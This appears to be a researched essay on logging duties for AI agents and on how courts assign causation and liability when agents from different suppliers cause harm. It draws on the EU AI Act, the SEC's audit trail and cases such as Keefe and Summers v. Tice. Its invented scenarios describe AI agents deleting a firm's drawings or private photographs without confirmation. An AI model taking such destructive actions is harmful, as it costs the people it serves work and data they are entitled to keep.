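The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person should get credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

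These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus also clarified who can use this exemption.

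Even when the duties apply, a company could probably comply without recording enough to separate one agent's act from another's. Suppose three agents from different suppliers each score a job applicant, and a fourth rejects anyone with a low total. A log with the application, the total and the rejection might serve all three purposes in Article 12 without showing which agent's score made the difference. The article refers throughout to the system and does not mention individual agents, the messages between them or the order in which those messages arrived, though a regulator could argue that proper monitoring needs the separate scores. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under a party's own control, so each supplier could keep its own part and nobody would have to make the parts match.

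The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An equivalent list for payments would include the invoice, the vendor database and the employee who approved the payment. The agents in the payment example and at PocketOS probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 12 would not apply to them.

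Technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* describes a European draft, EN 18229-1, which covers how to implement logging and what a deployer needs to monitor. The draft relies on risk management to identify which events to record. A log would therefore include the order of two approvals only if someone had identified that order as a risk.

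The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It too is designed for use with a risk management system. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, already refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European edition may take longer, since in January 2026 iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave its publication date as 14 June 2027.

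### Duties in the United States

In the United States, logging requirements come mostly from sector-specific rules. The federal HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and health insurers to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient records. This covers an AI agent opening a patient's file, but the rule does not list the fields to record.

California's duty for employers is more detailed. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU minimum. This includes both the data that went into a decision about an applicant or employee and the result. An investigator could use these records to establish what a hiring agent received, but not necessarily which of several agents decided the outcome.

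California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A developer can write such a report without having kept the records needed to establish what caused the incident.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Securities regulators have long faced a version of the multi-agent problem, because trading programs from competing firms react to one another within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Twenty days later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single record of all orders.

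The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that regulators previously had to combine separate records, which was slow and prone to error. The SEC adopted Rule 613, the rule for the new system, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The Consolidated Audit Trail covers US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report when an order originates, when one firm sends it to another, when the other receives it, and any change, cancellation or trade. The system connects these reports using what its plan calls a "daisy chain approach". For example, a broker numbers a customer's order 17 and sends it to a second broker, which numbers it 204 and sends it to an exchange, which numbers it 9. The reports connect 17 to 204 and 204 to 9,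 and the central database gives the chain one identifier. No firm needs to see another's records. The same method would let suppliers in a multi-agent deployment link their records of the same task.

Cancelled orders matter because some traders place orders only to mislead others, a practice called spoofing. A spoofer might place large orders to sell, wait for the price to fall, buy at the lower price and then cancel the sell orders. An older reporting system, which the SEC still uses, records only completed trades, so it omits the misleading orders. Logs that omit AI agents' failed attempts have the same weakness.

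The release gives figures for the system's volume and cost. In 2016 the SEC expected it to take in about 58 billion records a day and cost $55.8 million a year to run. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The budget originally approved for 2025 was over $248 million, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

### Clocks and algorithm identities

Trading rules also limit how far a firm's clock may drift from official time. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported that US exchanges had to stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock-Sync Mandate* (2016) described the limit for brokers being cut from one second to 50 milliseconds. The EU's limits took effect in January 2018.

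Two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions, so the order of two events is certain only if the recorded gap is more than twice the limit:

| Whose clock | Maximum error | Order is certain if the gap exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| US brokers, electronic orders | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| US brokers, manual orders | 1 second | 2 seconds |
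| EU firms, high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| EU firms, other algorithmic trading | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| EU firms, trading by voice | 1 second | 2 seconds |

Agents A and B recorded their approvals 360 milliseconds apart. If both agents' clocks had met the limit on clock error for American brokers' electronic orders, the company could prove that A approved first, though it could not if the gap were only 80 milliseconds.

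EU rules also require firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision and for carrying it out. Firms must give each algorithm a code that is unique to its program code or trading strategy, and must never reuse it for another. Firms that do high-frequency trading must keep their order records for five years. These rules are stricter than anything in OpenTelemetry's agent conventions, which don't always require even the agent's name.

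But when several algorithms contribute to a trade, the firm reports only the one "primarily responsible", which it picks using criteria it set in advance. This convention makes the reports consistent, but it doesn't establish which algorithm caused the trade. Under a similar rule for payments, a firm might always name the agent that sent the money, even when the decisive mistake was in an approval. An investigator could still use the code to find the reported algorithm, but would also need the other algorithms' records.

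To determine why an algorithm placed an order, an investigator needs the program, its settings and the market data it received, because neither the American nor the European identifiers show the reason.

### The audit trail in late 2026

The Consolidated Audit Trail is still operating, but the SEC plans to take it over from the exchanges. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed replacing Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26 (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it designates, and Congress would fund the system. Comments are open until 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman said in August that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

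According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and those used only for manual orders and allocation reports to stay within one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. Designers of agent logs could also require clock-check results to be kept, since they would show whether the clocks were right on the day of an incident.

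In January 2026, the SEC approved removing names, addresses and other personal details from the consolidated audit trail. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trading across brokers, but they must ask the brokers if they need to know who the customer is. In March, the SEC also approved keeping data for less time, as XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports.

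### Who or what caused the 2010 crash

At its lowest on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The fall was especially sharp in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investigators had detailed records of E-Mini orders, but official and academic accounts still disagreed about the cause.

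In September 2010, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report. It focused on a mutual fund company that had begun selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. The algorithm finished selling in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

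CME disputed this emphasis. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. The algorithm sold more than half of them while the price was recovering.

The joint report described a market already under stress, in which buyers withdrew as prices fell. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found from transaction records that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This supports an explanation based on market structure, since traders who behave as usual can still fail to absorb an unusually large sale.

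In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing. They alleged that on the day of the 2010 flash crash his program kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million in the E-Mini market, between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders there. They said this helped create the imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash. Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall, but his orders could already have driven buyers away. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which requires proof that the conduct caused a crash.

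Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) examined order-book data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the joint report's explanation that market conditions and a large, badly executed sale together caused it.

These accounts partly answer different questions:

| Suspected cause | A possible alternative | What the order records leave open |
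|---|---|---|
| The mutual fund company's algorithm | The same sale with a price limit, or spread over five hours | Whether enough buyers would have stayed in the market |
| Market structure | The same orders under rules that paused trading earlier | How traders would have behaved under those rules |
| Sarao's spoofing | The same afternoon without his orders | Which other traders reacted to them, and how strongly |

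Even complete order records may not be enough to identify but-for causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that prices collapse when selling pressure exceeds 100 units. The large sale contributes 60, the spoofing 20 and everyone else's selling 50, for a total of 130. Without the sale, the total is 70 and there is no crash. Without the spoofing, it is 110 and the crash still happens, so the sale is a but-for cause and the spoofing is not. But if the market could have absorbed 115 units, removing the spoofing would also have prevented the crash, making it a but-for cause too. The order records are the same in both cases. They don't show how much selling the market could have absorbed, because that depends on what other traders would have done.

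Another reason the Consolidated Audit Trail would not have settled the dispute is that it covers shares and options, whereas the large sale and Sarao's orders were both in futures.

Nobody could re-run the market of 6 May, because the traders' programs belonged to many competing firms and people had made some of the decisions. Investigators can re-run a multi-agent deployment only if each supplier has saved its agents' states. They also need an agreed alternative to the suspected act.

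## Proving causation when records are missing

Suppliers often have no saved states to restore, and sometimes no logs either. An investigator's options then depend on whether the missing evidence could ever have existed. A log of tool calls would show which agent sent a command, so if that evidence is missing, it's because nobody kept the log. But no log shows what an agent would have done under different instructions. Re-running the agent can estimate this unless the provider has withdrawn the model, but it can't show how a person would have reacted to a warning that nobody gave.

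According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement similarly distinguishes evidence that somebody destroyed, tampered with or never gathered from uncertainty that comes from the opacity of AI itself.

An invented case shows how the legal rules differ. An architecture firm uses a filing agent from supplier X and a backup agent from supplier Y, and gives both the same key to its cloud storage. At 02:14, a command sent with that key deletes the firm's drawings, which cost $60,000 to recreate. The cloud provider's log shows which key was used but not which agent used it. Both agents were running at the time, and neither supplier stored its agent's tool calls. Both suppliers had carelessly released agents that could delete files without asking for confirmation.

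The firm should first look for another record of the command. The cloud provider may have stored the network address the command came from, and the companies hosting the models may still have copies of the calls. If only these two agents could have used the key, a complete log from one supplier is enough, because ruling out X's agent would leave only Y's.

### When the defendant should have kept the record

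Thomas Keefe worked as a ship's cook for more than 35 years, over 20 of them for the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company, which he blamed for his hearing loss. The company had a duty to measure the noise on its ships but never did, and it had disposed of the ships before he sued. The trial judge rejected the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) because the company had made it difficult or impossible for him to prove how loud the ships were. The court said that in such cases judges should "judge a claimant's evidence benevolently, and the defendant's evidence critically". Keefe had died before the trial, and his widow received £3,180 (Manx Radio, *Steam Packet loses compensation battle*).

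The Taskforce thinks courts could do the same for AI. Mandagere gives two of the Taskforce's examples: a developer that should have made sure an application recorded certain inputs, and a professional who should have written down a decision about whether an output was reliable.

The architecture firm would therefore have to show that the suppliers should have stored their agents' tool calls. A contract might require this. Without such a contract, the suppliers could argue that they followed common practice, since the OpenTelemetry conventions leave much of the detail off by default.

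*Keefe* lets the court view the firm's evidence favourably, but the firm must also have some evidence that points to X rather than Y. Suppose its IT manager remembers X's agent deleting test folders earlier that week, and X's engineer insists that this was impossible. *Keefe* would help the court to prefer the manager's account.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025) shows how narrow the rule can be. Elaine Johnstone worked from 1982 to 1989 in an office across a yard from a workshop where a mechanic blew asbestos dust out of brakes. She later died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The garage admitted that its practices were unsafe but denied that they had materially increased her risk. One expert estimated the mechanic's exposure at 4.71 units and the other at 1.0. Her husband argued that the judge should have used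 the higher figure because the garage had no air-monitoring records.

The court refused for several reasons, which Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) reproduces:

- The duty to keep such records began in March 1988 and covered only about a fifth of her employment.
- The records would have described the air in the workshop, not in her office.
- Nobody had shown that the garage had to keep them for more than five years, so it could have destroyed them by 1995.
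- The higher figure contradicted what the judge had found about the mechanic's work.

An investigator relying on a missing log should identify a duty to keep that record, check that the duty still applied when the record disappeared, and explain how the record would have helped answer the disputed question. If a supplier had to keep logs for six months and first heard of the deletion in the eighth month, it would have a good argument against applying *Keefe*.

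### Destroyed evidence in American courts

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for litigation but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. The rule applies only if the records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure that harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the whole case against that party, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of the records.

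Suppose X did store its agent's tool calls, and the architecture firm writes on Monday that it will sue. On Friday X's system automatically deletes the log because nobody turned off scheduled deletion. The judge might let the firm tell the jury about the loss, but could not tell the jury to presume that the log would have been unfavorable to X. If a manager had ordered the deletion to hide the log from the firm, the judge could give that instruction.

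The American federal rule covers only records that were lost. In England, *Keefe* also covers records that were never made. It doesn't require bad intent, but it does require a breach of duty that caused the difficulty of proof. A supplier that had a duty to log tool calls and never did may therefore be in a worse position in England than in an American federal court.

### Rebuilding the evidence by experiment

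The Taskforce expects experiments by experts to fill some gaps. Mills & Reeve describe experts reviewing prompts and generating different scenarios to find out how an AI system produced its output.

In the shared-key case, suppose an expert can still run both agents on that night's tasks, using a copy of the storage. In 200 runs each, X's agent deletes the drawings 12 times and Y's agent 4 times, which is 6% and 2%. If the agents act independently, the chance that only X's agent deletes them is 0.06 × 0.98 = 0.0588, and the chance that only Y's does is 0.02 × 0.94 = 0.0188. Since only one command arrived that night, the probability that it came from X's agent is

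0.0588/(0.0588 + 0.0188) = 76%.

That may be enough for an ordinary claim against X, with no special rule. X's expert would reply that 16 deletions are a small sample and that the copy may differ from the real storage. Some judges are also reluctant to use frequencies alone to decide who did something. If the two rates were equal, there would be a 50% probability for each supplier that its agent deleted the drawings. The firm would lose against both under the ordinary standard, even though one of the two agents certainly deleted them.

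Reconstruction can also hurt a claimant. In the High Court's *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd* (2019), an electrician said that noise at an aluminium factory in Swansea had damaged his hearing in the 1960s and 1970s. Nobody produced a noise survey of the factory. An engineer used a 1989 survey of another company's aluminium plant in Newport, though he accepted that it was of limited help, and concluded that an electrician's average exposure was unlikely to have regularly exceeded 90 decibels. The trial judge decided that *Keefe* did not apply, because *Keefe* had involved no expert evidence, and dismissed the claim. A High Court judge disagreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision later that year. In *Lost in Time* (2019), Keoghs welcomed the appeal ruling as good news for defendants.

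Testing a newer version of an agent is much like measuring the noise in Newport. The trial judge listed differences that could have made the Newport plant louder or quieter than the Swansea factory. An expert who can't run the original agent should make a similar list of changes to the model, the instructions and the tools.

### When nobody can say which agent did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Summers, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. He could not prove whose gun had injured his eye. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

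The American Law Institute put the rule into § 28(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*. The tentative draft shifts the burden of proof to the defendants if the claimant sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed the claimant to the risk, proves that at least one of them caused the harm, and cannot reasonably prove which.

If the two agents are equally likely to have deleted the drawings, the architecture firm meets these conditions. Each supplier must then prove that its agent did not send the command, and if neither can, both are liable for the $60,000. But the rule would not apply if Y had been careful, or if a third supplier had carelessly released an agent with the same key and the firm had not sued that supplier. Section 28 also refers to physical harm, so the suppliers could dispute whether lost data counts.

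They would also point out that Summers did nothing to create the confusion about the guns, whereas the firm chose to give both agents one key. That is a reasonable objection, and a court might reduce the firm's damages or even refuse to shift the burden of proof. The objection is much weaker if the suppliers instructed the firm to reuse the key.

Section 28(b) does not shift the burden of proof when the only unknown is what would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. Suppose the cloud provider's records show that X's agent sent the command, but X argues that a tired employee would have clicked "yes" even if the agent had asked for confirmation. The firm knows which defendant was involved, so it must still prove that asking would have prevented the harm.

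### Market share

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved too many possible defendants to apply the rule from *Summers*. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

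The method suits identical products that harm many people. Suppose three suppliers sell the same faulty open-source filing agent, and orchestrating agents automatically choose which supplier to use. The filing agent deletes files at 200 companies, each of which loses $10,000, and no records show which supplier's copy was used at each company. With market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the suppliers would pay $1,000,000, $600,000 and $400,000, which should be close to the total harm each one caused.

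Market-share liability doesn't suit the architecture firm's case, because a filing agent and a backup agent are different products with different risks. Dividing the loss by how many commands each agent usually sent would be no better, since an agent could send thousands of commands and never delete anything. Several American states have rejected market-share liability even for DES.

### Material increase in risk

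English law has a different exception. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with mesothelioma had breathed asbestos dust while working for several careless employers. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer's breach to have materially increased the risk.

The Taskforce suggests that a court might approach causation differently if the "black box" nature of an AI system makes it scientifically impossible to establish the right counterfactual. That would not obviously help the architecture firm, because an ordinary log would have identified the agent. *Keefe* fits the firm's case better. The argument for *Fairchild* is that the Lords considered *Summers* in deciding it, and Summers, like the firm, lacked only one fact needed for an ordinary claim.

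*Fairchild* is more useful when the firm knows that X's agent deleted the drawings but nobody can establish what a careful version would have done. Suppose old test results suggest that clearer instructions would have reduced the deletion rate from 6% to 4%. The carelessness then raised the risk by half, but it would have had to more than double the risk to probably be a but-for cause. A court that extended *Fairchild* to software could still find X liable.

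The case law gives good reasons to doubt that it would. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby's blindness could have been caused by too much oxygen, which was the hospital's fault, or by any of several natural conditions. The House of Lords held that nobody had properly established that the oxygen was the cause, and ordered a retrial on causation. The Lords approved that result in *Fairchild*. The increase in risk must also be material, and in *Johnstone* the judge put it at 0.1% or less and held that this was too small.

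The amount each defendant owes may also differ. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that a defendant liable under *Fairchild* pays only in proportion to the risk it created. Parliament changed this for mesothelioma but not for other harms. If the court applied *Fairchild* to the shared key and both suppliers had created equal risks, each would owe $30,000. If Y were insolvent, the firm would recover only half its loss, whereas under *Summers* it could recover all $60,000 from X.

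### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software as a product. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

The architecture firm could not use it, because only natural persons have a right to compensation and data used for professional purposes is excluded. It also does not cover money that an agent wrongly pays out. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

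Suppose instead that the key opens Maria's private cloud account and the deletion destroys family photographs, which a specialist charges €2,000 to recover. Both agents came onto the market in January 2027. Maria sues X.

Maria can first ask for evidence under Article 9. She needs enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the cloud provider's log and proof that X's agent was running. The court must then order X to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require X to present the evidence in an understandable form. X can also request evidence from Maria.

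Maria still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 offers her several presumptions:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| X fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| Maria shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| Maria shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
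| Maria establishes the defect, and the damage is of a kind typical of it | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, Maria faces excessive difficulty, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Withholding a log therefore leads to a presumption of defect, not of causation. Maria might rely on the fourth row for causation, because lost files are typical of an agent that deletes without confirmation. But the same argument applies to Y's agent, and only one of the two agents sent the command. Article 10 doesn't specify what a court should do in that case. On a literal reading, the court could presume causation against both suppliers, who could be jointly liable for the whole loss, as in *Summers*. A more cautious court might hold that the fourth row covers only the kind of harm a defect can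 cause, and doesn't help identify whose product caused it. Maria would then need the last row, and it is unclear whether a 50% chance makes the causal link "likely".

X has the right to rebut any of these presumptions, though a supplier with no records has much less evidence for doing so. X could rebut a presumption of defect with tests showing that the agent did ask for confirmation. A complete log with no deletion command at 02:14 would rebut a presumption of causation, and re-runs in which X's agent never touched the photographs might do so too.

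Under separate defences in Article 11, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving, for example, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. It can usually also escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. X owes Maria the same amount even if Y's agent contributed to the damage. Her own fault can reduce that amount, so X might argue that she should have used two keys.

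### The withdrawn directive and national laws

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which could have helped the architecture firm. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those by companies, and let courts presume under certain conditions that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

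Member states must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted published drafts in about a third of them. Germany passed its act on 8 October, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Maria were Austrian, she would have to rely on the existing national act until Austria passed its new law. Judges must interpret the existing act in line with the directive as far as they can.

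Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The Taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" in England under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Law Commission plans to review that question.

### Whether it pays to keep logs

Return to the $60,000 deletion, and suppose that X's agent is responsible for 25% of such incidents and Y's for 75%. Both suppliers were careless, no re-run is possible, and any log is complete and reliable. One supplier's log is then enough to identify the agent. The table gives each supplier's average payment per incident, assuming that they share any joint liability equally:

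| Rule | Supplier | Neither keeps a log | At least one keeps a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm must prove which agent did it | X | $0 | $15,000 |
| Firm must prove which agent did it | Y | $0 | $45,000 |
| Burden moves to the suppliers | X | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Burden moves to the suppliers | Y | $30,000 | $45,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, both suppliers do better without logs. Once the burden of proof shifts to the suppliers, X saves $15,000 by keeping a log, which also exposes Y whether or not Y agrees. A rule like *Summers* therefore gives the supplier of the safer agent a reason to log, provided it knows its agent is safer and logging costs less than it saves. If both suppliers expect to be responsible equally often, logging saves neither of them money on average.

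Article 9 covers only evidence that a defendant has, so a supplier with few logs has little to disclose that could be used against it. A detailed log may also reveal faults that nobody had noticed. Rule 37(e) does not penalise a supplier for never making a record, and *Johnstone* suggests that English courts will rarely hold the deletion of records against a defendant that no longer had to keep them.

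On the other hand, a supplier that keeps few logs risks having a court presume causation. Under the directive, Maria has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market. A supplier that keeps logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, could therefore face the presumption years after deleting the evidence that would have cleared it.

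If a log fails, a stronger presumption may make a careful supplier pay for harm it did not cause. Customers also have less reason to give each agent its own key if suppliers must pay whenever nobody can tell the agents apart. The IMDA working group in Singapore raised a related worry about moral hazard under strict liability. But it also recognised that cost, time and trade secrecy often keep people from establishing the full facts, and it listed legal presumptions among the options for further study.

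A specific duty to log would address both problems better than a general presumption. If suppliers had to record every deletion and which agent sent it, and keep those records for as long as someone could sue, *Keefe* would apply to a supplier that failed to do so. A supplier that complied could show what its agent had done. The duty would also have to cover customers, because if a customer gives two agents the same key, neither supplier can make the cloud provider's log show which agent used it.
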